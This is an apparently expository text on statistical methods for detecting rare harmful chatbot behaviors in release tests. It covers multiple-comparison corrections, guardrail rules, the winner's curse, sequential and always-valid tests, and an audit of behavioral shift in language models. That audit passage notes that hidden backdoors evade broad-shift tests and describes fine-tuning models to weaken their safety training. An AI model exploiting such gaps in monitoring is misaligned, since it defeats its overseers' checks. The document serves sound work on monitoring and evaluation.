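When nobody knows in advance which group to examine, researchers can use a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups in which a treatment has different effects. It begins with a decision tree, which divides users by a feature such as age or memory setting. The tree chooses the division that makes the estimated effects on the two sides differ most, then divides each side again in the same way.

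A single tree is unstable, so the forest averages hundreds or thousands of trees, each grown on a different random subset of the data. Each tree usually sets its divisions with some of its users and estimates the effects with others, which reduces overfitting to noise. The forest then estimates an effect for every user from features known before the test.

The company should then use fresh data to confirm any group it finds. Before the analysis, it randomly sets aside half of the users, keeping each person's conversations together. It runs the forest on the other half, writes down a definition of the most affected group, and tests that group once among the users it set aside. If the group was only a chance pattern, its apparent extra harm will usually disappear.

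Searching half of the data for the users whose behavior changed can work well for clicks or ratings, which provide many thousands of outcomes, but it works poorly with a few dozen events. In a test planned to detect a doubling, with about 70 events in total, the half used for the search has about 12 events in the control arm and 24 in the treatment arm. Suppose that the doubling is the same for everyone and that the company supplies 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each of which divides the 36 events evenly. There is a nearly 80% chance that at least one feature will produce a contrast as strong as 15 treatment events against 3 control events on one side and 9 against 9 on the other. This would look like a fivefold increase for some users and no change for the rest.

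A real pattern could easily look weaker than that. If the new version tripled the rate for half of the users and left the others unchanged, the typical counts would be 18 against 6 for the affected users and 6 against 6 for the rest. The search would often choose an irrelevant feature. Even if it chose the right one, a test on the half of the data not used in the search would confirm the tripling only about 60% of the time.

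When events are this scarce, the company can run the search on a milder and more common form of the behavior. Anthropic found sycophantic personal guidance in about 0.5% of conversations. At that rate, the control arm of a test with 235,000 conversations per arm would contain more than 1,000 such events. The company could then use the search results to choose one or two groups in which to count the severe cases, but the search would miss any group where severe harm rises and ordinary flattery does not.

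## Testing many behaviors at once

A company that checks ten behaviors in five groups of users runs 50 tests on a single release. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive, known as the familywise error rate, is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

About half of these false alarms would be apparent improvements. If only increases in unwanted behavior count as alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests falls to 40%. It also falls if the metrics tend to move together, as flattery and agreement with false claims probably do. A company that held back a release after any alarm would still often hold back versions whose behavior had not changed.

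### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose a test of six behaviors gives these p-values:

| Behavior | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | All three |
| Wrong medical advice | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Fueling anger | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
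| Invented sources | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Urging rash decisions | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | None |
| Needless refusals | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

Without a correction, the company would report five changes. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests and uses the result, 0.0083, as the threshold for every p-value, which only the change in flattery meets. This keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below 5% however the metrics are related, because that chance can't exceed the sum of each test's chance of a false positive.

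Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% divided by the number of tests still left, so the limit rises from 5%/6 to 5%/5 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit. Here the third p-value, 0.026, is above its limit of 0.0125, so the method reports only the first two changes. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never reports fewer changes.

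The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the expected share of false positives among the reported changes. The limit for each p-value is 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The reported changes are the result with the largest p-value within its limit and every result with a smaller p-value. In the table, 0.031 is the largest p-value within its limit, so four changes are reported, including the one at 0.026, which narrowly missed its own limit.

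Papers often give the result as adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 5%. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by the p-value's rank. The adjusted p-value is the smallest result at that rank or any later one. Fueling anger and invented sources both have an adjusted p-value of 0.0465.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections can give very different results when there are many tests. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports 166 tests of ways to make small models less sycophantic. Of these, 77 were significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, with p-values up to 0.0228, whereas Bonferroni would have set the threshold at 0.0003. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about 4 of the 77 could be false positives, but the method doesn't show which ones.

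Benjamini-Hochberg has a further drawback for release decisions, because the limit for a harm metric depends on which other metrics are in the list. Suppose the company adds 20 style metrics, such as reply length and emoji use, and all of them have clearly changed. The p-value of 0.048 for rash decisions now ranks 25th of 26 and passes. Adding 20 style metrics that had not changed would have made it harder for rash decisions to pass. Harm metrics should therefore be tested in a separate list.

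A correction matters even more when software chooses what to test. Madras and colleagues studied systems in which one language model searches for patterns in another model's behavior. Without a correction, 40% to 95% of the patterns these systems reported were false. A variant of Benjamini-Hochberg that allows for any dependence between tests reduced this to around the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries.

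### The price in sample size

A stricter limit requires more conversations. In the sample size formula, only the 1.96 changes. These figures are for detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 with Bonferroni:

| Metrics tested | Limit for each | Conversations per arm for 80% power | Increase in sample | Power with the original 235,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 235,000 | – | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 350,000 | 1.5 times | 59% |
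| 20 | 0.25% | 448,000 | 1.9 times | 41% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 512,000 | 2.2 times | 31% |
| 200 | 0.025% | 609,000 | 2.6 times | 19% |

Going from 1 metric to 20 nearly doubles the required sample, but going from 20 to 200 adds only about a third. All the metrics can use the same conversations, so a company that can collect enough to test 20 metrics can often collect enough to test many more. If it tests 20 metrics with a sample sized for one, correcting for multiple comparisons halves its power to detect a doubling of any one behavior.

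Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg recover some of that power, but sometimes only a little. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found an average power of 21% with Bonferroni, 22% with Holm and 26% with Benjamini-Hochberg. All three were also stricter than necessary. Bonferroni's familywise error rate was 3.8% with samples of 1,000 and only 0.2% with samples of 15. One reason is that with small counts, many tests can't produce a p-value low enough to pass.

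### Metrics with too few events

Suppose a metric has 5 events across two equal arms. The most uneven result, all 5 in the same arm, happens by chance 6.25% of the time, so the metric cannot reach significance at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction over 20 metrics, even 9 events are too few.

A test that can't reach significance adds no risk of a false positive, so it doesn't need a share of the 5% error allowance. Tarone's 1990 method uses this fact. It finds the smallest whole number K such that at most K metrics could reach significance at a limit of 5%/K, then applies that limit to every metric.

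For example, suppose that out of 20 metrics, 6 have at least 70 events, 2 have 7 events and 12 have 5 or fewer. Metrics with 7 events can't produce a p-value below 1.6%, and those with fewer events can't get even that low. At 5%/5, or 1%, only the six metrics with at least 70 events could reach significance, which is one too many for K to be 5. The same six could reach significance at 5%/6, or 0.83%, so K is 6. The company can therefore use a limit of 0.83% instead of 0.25%, which raises its power to detect a doubling in a metric with about 70 events from 41% to 56%.

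Leaving out metrics is only safe if the company chooses them by their combined count in both arms. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) explains that the lowest p-value Fisher's exact test can reach depends only on such totals, so leaving out tests that could never reach significance doesn't distort the others. Leaving out a metric because it has few events in the treatment arm would distort them, since that count is part of the result.

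*Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) describes a simpler version, which sets aside every metric that could never pass the ordinary Bonferroni limit and corrects only for the rest. In the example, it gives the same 0.83%.

Under Tarone's method, a result can be significant at a strict overall level but not at a looser one, because K changes with the level. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* offers a replacement without this flaw. The new method uses the highest shared p-value cutoff at which the metrics' actual false positive rates add up to no more than 5%. These rates are often well below the nominal ones when counts are small. The new method reports every change that Tarone's method would, and sometimes more.

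None of this shows that the omitted behaviors are safe. If all 5 cases of encouraging self-harm are in the treatment arm, someone should read them, even though 5 cases are too few for the p-value to fall below 5%. The company could also pool the rare harms into one count. Twelve metrics with 4 events each would give 48 events, enough for a slightly better than even chance of detecting a change if all twelve rates doubled. If only one rate doubled, the total would barely change.

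Pooling works best when a change affects many measures slightly. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use it in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it less accurate. In one case, accuracy fell by only 0.79 points across several benchmarks, but a single test on all the questions gave a p-value of 0.000017.

### When every metric has to pass

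Bonferroni and Holm corrections suit a company that acts on any single alarm. Many companies instead require every guardrail metric to pass a non-inferiority test, which rules out an increase larger than a set margin. A version that is worse on one metric by the full margin then passes overall only if that metric's test wrongly passes it. If each test is run at the 5% level, this happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the number of metrics, so the level needs no correction.

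When a version must pass every test, good versions can fail. If each test has 80% power and the metrics are independent, a version that is exactly as safe as the old one passes all 10 tests about 11% of the time and all 20 tests about 1% of the time. The European drug regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) describes the same situation for drugs that must succeed on several measures. It requires no correction of the false positive rate, but warns that the chances of missing a real benefit can add up.

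Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that the music service Spotify uses. It recommends a release only if all four of these conditions hold:

| Type of metric | Condition | False positive rate for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one has significantly improved | 5% divided by the number of success metrics |
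| Guardrail | All pass a non-inferiority test | 5% |
| Deterioration (including all success and guardrail metrics) | None has significantly worsened | An equal share of a separate 5% |
| Quality of the test itself | No check fails | An equal share of that same 5% |

One quality check is whether each arm received its intended share of users. The deterioration tests also cover guardrail metrics, because a metric can be significantly worse and still pass its non-inferiority test if it worsened by less than the margin.

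To keep 80% power for the whole decision, the rule splits the 20% chance of a miss among the guardrail metrics and the success metrics, counting all the success metrics together as one. It also allows for false alarms from the deterioration and quality tests. With 5 success metrics, 5 guardrail metrics, 2 extra deterioration metrics and 2 quality checks, each success and guardrail test needs about 97% power.

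For a chatbot with 20 guardrails and no success metric or deterioration tests, each guardrail needs 99% power. Ruling out a doubling in a behavior that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations then takes 315,000 conversations per arm, instead of 124,000 at 80% power. This is the worst case, and correlated guardrails would need fewer.

A rare harm with only a handful of recorded events will almost never block a release if it is classified as a deterioration metric, but will nearly always block one if it is classified as a guardrail.

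EMEA also allows tests in a fixed order of importance, each at the full 5% level, as long as no claims are based on tests after the first non-significant result. This is less useful for chatbots because the most serious harm is often the rarest, so the first test would usually be non-significant and end the sequence.

### Should harm metrics be corrected at all?

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but misses more real shifts, and a missed harm can be far worse than a delayed release. Drug regulators have long faced this problem because trials track so many possible side effects. EMEA calls a correction "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when many tests serve only to flag possible risks. Benda (2017) explains in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* that regulators want evidence that harm is absent, which a failure to prove harm does not provide.

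Some epidemiologists go further. *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data* summarizes Rothman's view that epidemiology needs no corrections at all. In this view, people who apply a correction presume that chance explains everything, while researchers assume that nature follows laws people can discover.

Others think uncorrected results mislead. In its guidance, the US drug regulator, the FDA, accepts that missed harms are usually the greater concern, but still considers corrections appropriate and advises care with uncorrected findings. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that skipping any formal correction is "wildly impractical" in large searches. A company with 200 harm metrics would falsely report an average of 5 increases per release, and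 staff may stop investigating if they keep finding no real problem. Delays also prolong any other harms that the new version would reduce.

Supporters of uncorrected flags can reply that a flag need only start an investigation. The company could read the flagged conversations and repeat the test with new users. If it acts only when both tests are significant at 5%, the false positive rate for each metric is 0.25%, the same as with a Bonferroni correction for 20 metrics. The two tests together would detect a real doubling 64% of the time, compared with 41% for one corrected test. The second test needs another 235,000 conversations per arm, but the company runs it only after a flag.

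Greenland and Hofman think a Bonferroni correction makes sense only when real effects are very unlikely and false positives are much worse than misses. As an illustration, suppose a company tests 20 harm metrics, each with a 1 in 100 chance of having really doubled, and acts only on increases. Bonferroni cuts the chance of a false alarm per metric from 2.5% to 0.125%, but raises the chance of missing a doubling from 20% to 59%. Skipping the correction is then better if a miss is more than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance of a doubling is only 1 in 1,000, a miss has to be more than about 60 times as bad.

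For severe harm in a product with millions of users, missing a real shift could easily be 60 times as bad as a week's delay. That favors testing a short list of severe harms without correcting for multiple comparisons, and applying the correction to long lists of minor ones.

Other methods fall between these extremes. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* reviews several that use the links between related side effects. One is the double false discovery rate, which first looks for groups of related harms that show a signal and then for individual harms within those groups. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, which concerns drug safety in pregnancy, reports that the network prefers this method to the ordinary false discovery rate because it is simple and performs better. The network considers the expert review afterward to be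 the most important step.

Greenland and Hofman favor hierarchical models, which estimate related effects together and pull extreme values toward the group's average. If a new version validates more delusions and agrees with more false claims, each increase makes the other more credible.

### Choosing the best of several versions

Companies often test several versions of a chatbot and release the one with the best result. That result usually overstates how well the version really performs, because the winner tends to have been lucky as well. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

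Suppose eight versions all have a true rate of 1 in 10,000, and each has 235,000 conversations. The expected count is 23.5 events per version, but the lowest of the eight counts will average about 17. The version with the lowest count will seem to have reduced the harm by more than a quarter. After release, even though its true rate is the same, its rate will seem to rise by about 40%.

Testing several candidates also makes it more likely that a worse version passes the guardrails. If eight versions are all worse by the full margin and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes is 34%. The company can prevent this increase by choosing one candidate first, then running the non-inferiority tests on only that candidate with new users.

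*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a case in which the bias is useful. A developer scores several models on a fixed set of questions, keeps the best one, trains it further and wants to know whether the update has improved it. Reusing the winner's old scores makes the update less likely to be approved by luck, because it has to beat an inflated score. The developer also has to run only the updated model, so 256 new answers give 256 comparisons. The usual advice is to discard the old scores because they are inflated and run both models on new questions, which would give only 128 comparisons.

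Chen and Li proved that, under certain conditions, this audit has at most a 5% chance of approving an update that is no better than its predecessor, even if the competing models tend to fail on the same questions. In their experiments, the winning models' scores were too high by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points on average.

One experiment tested the audit on 48 updates to models that classify bank customers' messages. Half used training meant to help, and half used training meant to cause damage. The audit approved 22 of the 24 updates meant to help and none of the others. An audit with only new questions approved 21 of the updates meant to help and none of the others, so the first audit's main benefit in this experiment was lower cost. The difference was larger in an older set of 112 updates that all improved accuracy, where the first audit approved 99 and the one with only new questions approved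 86.

The proof does not apply to the way companies usually choose chatbots. It requires the same yes-or-no score for choosing the winner and auditing the update, but a company may choose by thumbs-up ratings or return visits and then audit for harm. Chen and Li constructed an example in which choosing by a different score raises the rate of wrong approvals to 5.3%, a small excess. They don't claim that every mismatch causes one.

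For sycophancy, the bias could well be in the dangerous direction. If flattery leads to more thumbs-up clicks, the version with the most clicks will tend to be one that happened to flatter more than usual during the test. An update that flatters just as much on average would then look like an improvement.

The guarantee covers only false claims of improvement, even if the company uses the same harm metric to choose and to audit. A company that tests whether the update is more harmful will get too many false alarms, because it is comparing the update with an unusually low count.

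Other conditions are hard to meet. The questions must be independent, but many conversations by the same user are not. The developer must fix the plan for the update before seeing the scores, so it can't study the winner's failures and train against them. The guarantee covers only a single update, and the chance of at least one wrong approval grows over a series of releases.

The audit has too little data to assess rare harms. It counts only the questions on which the two models' scores differ, and it needs at least five of these, all in the update's favor, to approve anything. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, 256 ordinary conversations would almost never produce even one such difference. For a rare harm, the company still needs a new test of the chosen version, with enough conversations to produce dozens of events and none of the data used to choose it.

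## Checking results while the test is running

While a test runs, people keep talking to a version that may be harming them. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations and the new version makes it ten times as common. The company has planned for 235,000 conversations per arm, enough to detect a doubling. If nobody checks the results until the end, about 235 conversations in the treatment arm will contain the behavior. A tenth of the way through, there would be about 24 such conversations in the treatment arm and 2 in the control arm, and anyone who saw those counts would want to stop the test.

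An ordinary test has a 5% false positive rate only if the analyst runs it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Analysts often run it repeatedly as data come in and stop at the first significant result, a practice known as peeking. Each additional look raises the probability that random variation alone will produce a significant result.

Ham, Lindon and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, simulated experiments with no real effect and ran an ordinary test after every new observation. The false positive rate should have been 10%, but by the 500th observation it had reached 70%. Checking less often lowers the rate, but a company that checks a test at the 5% level once a day for two weeks still has a false positive rate of about 22%. Lindon and Malek (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, note that with no limit on the sample, a false positive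 is certain eventually.

Forbidding early looks at the results is unrealistic for most organizations, according to a May 2026 Spotify comparison of testing platforms. It would also be the wrong policy for a test meant to detect harm. Two families of statistical tests allow early looks and still limit false alarms.

### Group sequential tests

A group sequential test has a limited number of looks and divides the 5% false positive allowance among them. A spending function sets how much of the allowance the test may have used by each point. One common choice multiplies 5% by the square of the share of data collected so far:

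| Share of planned events | Allowance used so far | Allowance for this look |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| 50% | 1.25% | 0.94% |
| 75% | 2.81% | 1.56% |
| 100% | 5.00% | 2.19% |

In a test planned for 70 events, the first look comes after about 18. Little of the false-positive allowance is available at that point, so the test would stop only if the events split 16 to 2 or more unevenly between the two versions. A tenfold increase would produce such a split 78% of the time, and a doubling 3% of the time. Early looks therefore catch mainly very large increases, and they leave most of the allowance for the final analysis.

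Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains that the main weakness is having to predict the final sample size. In its simulations, tests that ran to twice the planned size had a false positive rate of 7% to 8%, because they had already used the whole allowance. For rare events, a company can avoid this problem by planning for a number of events instead of a number of conversations.

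Spotify has published conflicting advice on whether the analyst must also set the times of the looks in advance. The 2026 comparison says this is necessary, while the earlier article calls that a common misunderstanding. The earlier article is right about tests that use a spending function, because the analyst can recalculate the threshold for whatever share of the data has arrived. However, the results so far must not influence when the next look happens.

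### Always-valid tests

An always-valid test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if the two versions behaved alike. Each bet's result multiplies the stake, and the test reports a change when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the false positive rate (for example, 20 for a rate of 5%).

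The guarantee comes from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. If W is never negative, starts at 1 and never rises on average under the null hypothesis, then:

P(Wₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

The inequality means that someone who starts with 1 dollar and plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 20 dollars would leave with more than 1 dollar on average, which is impossible in fair games. The inequality covers every n at once, so the company can check the results after each observation, stop whenever it likes, or extend the test.

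This freedom costs power. Spotify's simulations had 500 people per arm and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which a single one-sided test at the end would detect about 93% of the time:

| Method | 14 looks | 56 looks | A look after every observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential, correct planned size | 90% | 89% | Not practical |
| Always-valid, tuned to the true effect | 72% | 75% | 77% |
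| Ordinary tests with a Bonferroni correction | 75% | 62% | 40% |

The always-valid tests had false positive rates of 1% to 3%, well below the permitted 5%, because they allow for an unlimited number of looks, more than were actually taken. The advantage of group sequential tests depends on planning the sample size accurately. When the company planned for 750 people per arm and got 500, power fell to about 82% with the spending function in the table above, and to about 71% with one that saves more of the 5% false positive allowance for the end.

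According to the 2026 comparison, group sequential tests increase the required sample size by a few percent, and always-valid tests increase it by up to about 50%. Spotify, which sells a testing platform, long favored group sequential tests, but it recommends always-valid tests when data arrive continuously and the main aim is to catch large deteriorations early.

Bayesian tests, which some platforms advertise as a way to avoid this problem, calculate the probability that one version is better, given the data and a prior assumption about likely effects. Spotify showed in September 2026 that the usual default, which treats all effects as equally plausible and stops at 95% probability, has the same false positive rate as peeking. Another Bayesian method stops when the Bayes factor, the ratio of the evidence for a change to the evidence for none, passes a threshold. This method controls false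 positives and is mathematically the same as a standard always-valid test. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a hierarchy of such guarantees and attributes much of the confusion to people discussing Bayesian testing as if it were one method.

### Watching only the events

Lindon and Malek's test suits rare behavior because it ignores conversations without events. When an event occurs, the analyst records only which arm it came from. With arms of equal size, the chance that it came from the treatment arm is 1/2 if the rate is unchanged and 2/3 if the treatment has doubled it.

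A gambler who bets on a doubling multiplies the stake by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, after an event in the treatment arm, and by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3, after one in the control arm. If nothing has changed, these two results are equally likely and average exactly 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate really has doubled, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by:

2/3 × ln(4/3) + 1/3 × ln(2/3) = 0.057 per event

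The stake takes about 55 events on average to reach 20. It has to gain ln 20, or 3.00 nats (the unit for evidence measured in natural logarithms). That would take roughly 53 events if the stake stopped at exactly 20, but the last bet usually raises it slightly higher.

The number of events needed to stop varies a lot from test to test. About half of tests would stop by the 43rd event, but it takes about 80 events for 80% to stop. An ordinary one-sided test, which also looks only for an increase, needs about 56 events for 80% power (the earlier figure of 70 was for a two-sided test). The company therefore has to be ready to collect about 43% more events than the ordinary test needs, in line with Spotify's estimate. If it ends the test at 80 events even without a detection, it will use about 47 on average when the rate has doubled, fewer than the ordinary test.

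The savings are much larger when the harm is worse than planned for. These are the average results at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 when the gambler always bets on a doubling:

| True rate ratio | Events before the test stops, both arms | Events in the treatment arm by then | Events in the treatment arm after 235,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 37 | 47 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 | 71 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 118 |
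| 10 | 14 | 13 | 235 |

With a tenfold increase, the test would stop after about 13,000 conversations per arm. Ham and colleagues report that their method would have stopped a Netflix experiment with 30,000 people after the first 100. Stopping that early requires an outcome that nearly every participant produces, and 100 chatbot users would almost never produce a single event at these rates.

### When the size of the change is unknown

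If the true rate ratio is below about 1.41, a stake placed on a doubling shrinks on average, and the test may never detect the increase. The usual solution is to divide the initial stake among many bets, each on a different rate ratio, and add up their values. Bets on the wrong ratios lose most of their money, but those near the right one grow and eventually make up most of the total.

If the gambler spreads the stake evenly over every possible chance from 0 to 1 that an event comes from the treatment arm, the total has a simple formula. It is a special case of one that Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give for events arriving over time. With N events in total and T in the treatment arm:

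W = 2ᴺ / [(N + 1) × (number of ways to choose T events from N)]

If exactly two-thirds of events fall in the treatment arm, this total reaches 20 after 90 events, split 60 to 30. The single bet on a doubling reaches 20 after 54 events, split 36 to 18, so not knowing the ratio adds 36 events. Part of the increase comes from also betting on decreases, and spreading the stake only over increases lowers the requirement to about 77 events. In the long run, the evidence grows at the same rate per event as with the right bet, so spreading the stake matters less in longer tests.

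Lindon and Kallus also compare such methods with one that approximates the difference in counts by a bell curve. By their formulas, evidence from the approximation grows about 2% more slowly for a doubling and 14% more slowly for a tenfold increase. A more serious drawback for rare harms is that the approximation can give too many false alarms while counts are small, which is when a company would most like to rely on early results.

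### Changes in traffic

The number of events per hour can rise and fall sharply without affecting the test. If traffic triples in the evening, or a news story prompts more people to talk about conspiracies, events become more frequent by the same factor in both arms. If the versions behave alike, the next event is still equally likely to come from either arm.

Lindon and Malek illustrate this with two versions of a sign-up page at a streaming company. An analysis that assumed constant sign-up rates produced contradictory confidence intervals, which showed that the rates were changing. An analysis that assumed only that the ratio between the rates was constant worked as expected and found a winner in about one week instead of nine. At the same company, the event-by-event test took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices, by comparing how often videos started successfully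 in each arm.

Lindon and Kallus describe a case closer to harm monitoring. Engineers had rewritten part of an Android app to make playback faster, but the new code caused crashes. A test on the arrival times of customer support calls detected the difference almost immediately.

Changes that affect only one arm don't cancel out. If reviewers finish labeling the treatment arm's conversations first, its events will arrive early and look like an increase, so both arms should share one labeling queue. Reviewers should also confirm the judge's flags before they are counted in the test. With the judge from the earlier example (90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity), a doubling of the behavior's rate would raise the treatment arm's share of all flags from 50% to only 52%, and even a bet on exactly that share would need about 3,800 flags to detect the change.

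### An audit of two models on the same prompts

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) applies the betting approach to language models. In its test, which involves no users, an old and a new model answer the same prompts, and an automatic scorer rates each answer from 0 to 1 for a behavior such as toxicity.

A small neural network, φ, converts these scores into bets. It trains only on earlier batches of prompts, so it cannot adjust a bet after seeing the result. Each prompt multiplies the stake by this betting score:

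[1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)] / exp(ε)

The number ε is a tolerance for differences too small to matter. When ε is zero, any difference between the two distributions of scores counts as a change. A larger ε reduces the stake a little at every prompt, so the stake grows only if the models differ by more than the tolerance. The test reports a change when the stake reaches 20.

For the toxicity experiment, Richter and colleagues weakened the safety training of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten versions of each model during fine-tuning and compared each version with the original on up to 2,000 prompts. With Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. False alarms stayed below 5% when both sets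 of answers came from the same model.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, such as classification and writing code, also made it more toxic. With a tolerance of 0.0038, about the difference that changing the sampling settings makes, the test detected all five fine-tuned models within 4,000 prompts. The test detected shifts less often as the tolerance approached each model's actual distance from the original. In a separate comparison of translation quality, 100 prompts were enough to distinguish two models in nearly every run.

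These changes affected a large share of answers. A doubling from 1 in 10,000 adds only one bad answer per 10,000 prompts, so a sample of several hundred would usually contain none. Even if φ made the best possible bet from the start, the test would still need the same 53 or so bad answers, and collecting them would take about 176,000 prompts per model. A real network would also need examples of the behavior to learn from.

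The tolerance is another obstacle. By the test's measure of distance, this doubling is a change of less than 0.0001, while the smallest nonzero tolerance in the toxicity experiments was 0.0038. With that tolerance, the doubling would pass the test however many prompts the company used. Richter and colleagues say their method is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as backdoors that ordinary prompts don't trigger. It works well as a quick check for broad shifts, and a company could run it before exposing any users.

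### Users who return during the test

The event-by-event test assumes that each event is an independent coin toss, but one person's events all come from the same arm. If a single user in the treatment arm has 11 events in a row, the bet on a doubling multiplies the stake by 24 and the test stops. The simplest fix, as in an ordinary test, is to count each affected user once, at their first event, and to track repeated harm separately.

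Tests based on averages have a less obvious problem, which Spotify calls "peeking problem 2.0". Many sequential tests assume that a user's data are complete when that user enters the analysis. But if the metric is an average over all days so far, each new look at the results adds both new users and more days of data from existing users. Information then stops growing in proportion to the number of users, which the test relies on, so its thresholds no longer keep the false positive rate at 5%. This can happen even when a single analysis of the same data at the end would be valid.

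Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* tested a solution in simulations with up to 20 measurements per user. At each look, the analyst calculates standard errors clustered by user, as in an ordinary test with repeat users, and then applies the group sequential thresholds. This returned the false positive rate to 5%. Another way to avoid the problem is to count each user's events only over a fixed window, such as the first seven days, and add users to the analysis when their window ends. A seven-day window delays every result by a week.

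Ham and colleagues developed an always-valid method for experiments that re-randomize each person every period. It treats what a person would do under either version as fixed and uses only the randomness of the assignments, so it needs no assumptions about how a person's behavior in different periods is related. A chatbot test that keeps each user on one version has only one random assignment per person, so more days of data can't replace more users.

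### Stopping for harm and declaring success

A company can require less evidence to stop a test for harm than to declare a new version safe. Researchers did this in a large trial of RotaTeq, Merck's rotavirus vaccine. The makers of an earlier rotavirus vaccine had withdrawn it in 1999 after reports that it caused intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in about one extra infant per 10,000. Merck therefore needed a trial that was large enough to study a very rare harm and that could stop quickly if the harm appeared.

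Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, describe the design. About 70,000 infants received either the vaccine or a placebo at random. A safety board watched the cases of intussusception as they occurred and considered only which group each belonged to, as in the coin comparison. It had two different standards:

| Decision | When | Evidence required |
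|---|---|---|
| Stop for harm | At any time | The 95% interval for the relative risk lies entirely above 1 |
| Declare the vaccine acceptable | After at least 60,000 infants | The 95% interval lies entirely at or below 10, and the trial never reached a harm limit |

The designers chose not to correct the first rule for repeated looks, accepting more false alarms in exchange for earlier warnings. In their simulations, a safe vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering a stop, and a vaccine that raised the risk sixfold or more was almost certain to trigger one.

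The false alarm rate stayed this low partly because there were so few cases. The planners expected about eight in the six weeks after any dose, and an exact test at this level can't trigger a stop before the sixth case, and then only if all six are in the vaccine group. A chatbot test with 70 events would have many more chances for a false alarm, so it should use a sequential test even for harm.

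The company can stop a betting test sooner by lowering the threshold. If it accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%, the stake has to reach only 10 instead of 20, and detecting a doubling takes about 41 events instead of 53. If it monitors 20 harms and wants a 5% chance of any false alarm, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 400. Detecting a doubling then takes about 106 events, twice as many as with a threshold of 20, because the logarithm of 400 is twice that of 20.

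The company can wait until the planned end of the A/B test and then run the usual non-inferiority test to declare the version safe. Monitoring for harm doesn't make a wrong pass more likely, because stopping early for harm can only prevent a version from passing. The non-inferiority test therefore needs no correction for the earlier looks, unless the company can also declare success early. But a safe version becomes slightly less likely to pass, because a false alarm might end the A/B test early.

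According to Spotify's 2026 comparison, the commercial platforms GrowthBook and LaunchDarkly monitor guardrail metrics with one-sided sequential tests and automatically return users to the old version when a metric worsens. Other platforms show a warning but leave the decision to staff. Automatic rollback for harmful replies would still require someone to label conversations while the test runs.

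### Estimates after an early stop

A test that stops early for harm usually exaggerates the increase, because the stop occurs when chance has pushed the counts in that direction. With the bet on a doubling, the splits that stop the test show how strong this effect is:

| Split when the test stops | Total events | Apparent rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 2 | 16 | 7.0 |
| 22 to 8 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 29 to 13 | 42 | 2.2 |
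| 48 to 26 | 74 | 1.8 |

All four results can occur when the true ratio is 2. A test that stops after 16 events will always produce an estimate of at least a sevenfold increase, and one that stops late will slightly underestimate the change. The company can act on the alarm in every case, but it should not tell the public or its own engineers that harm rose sevenfold.

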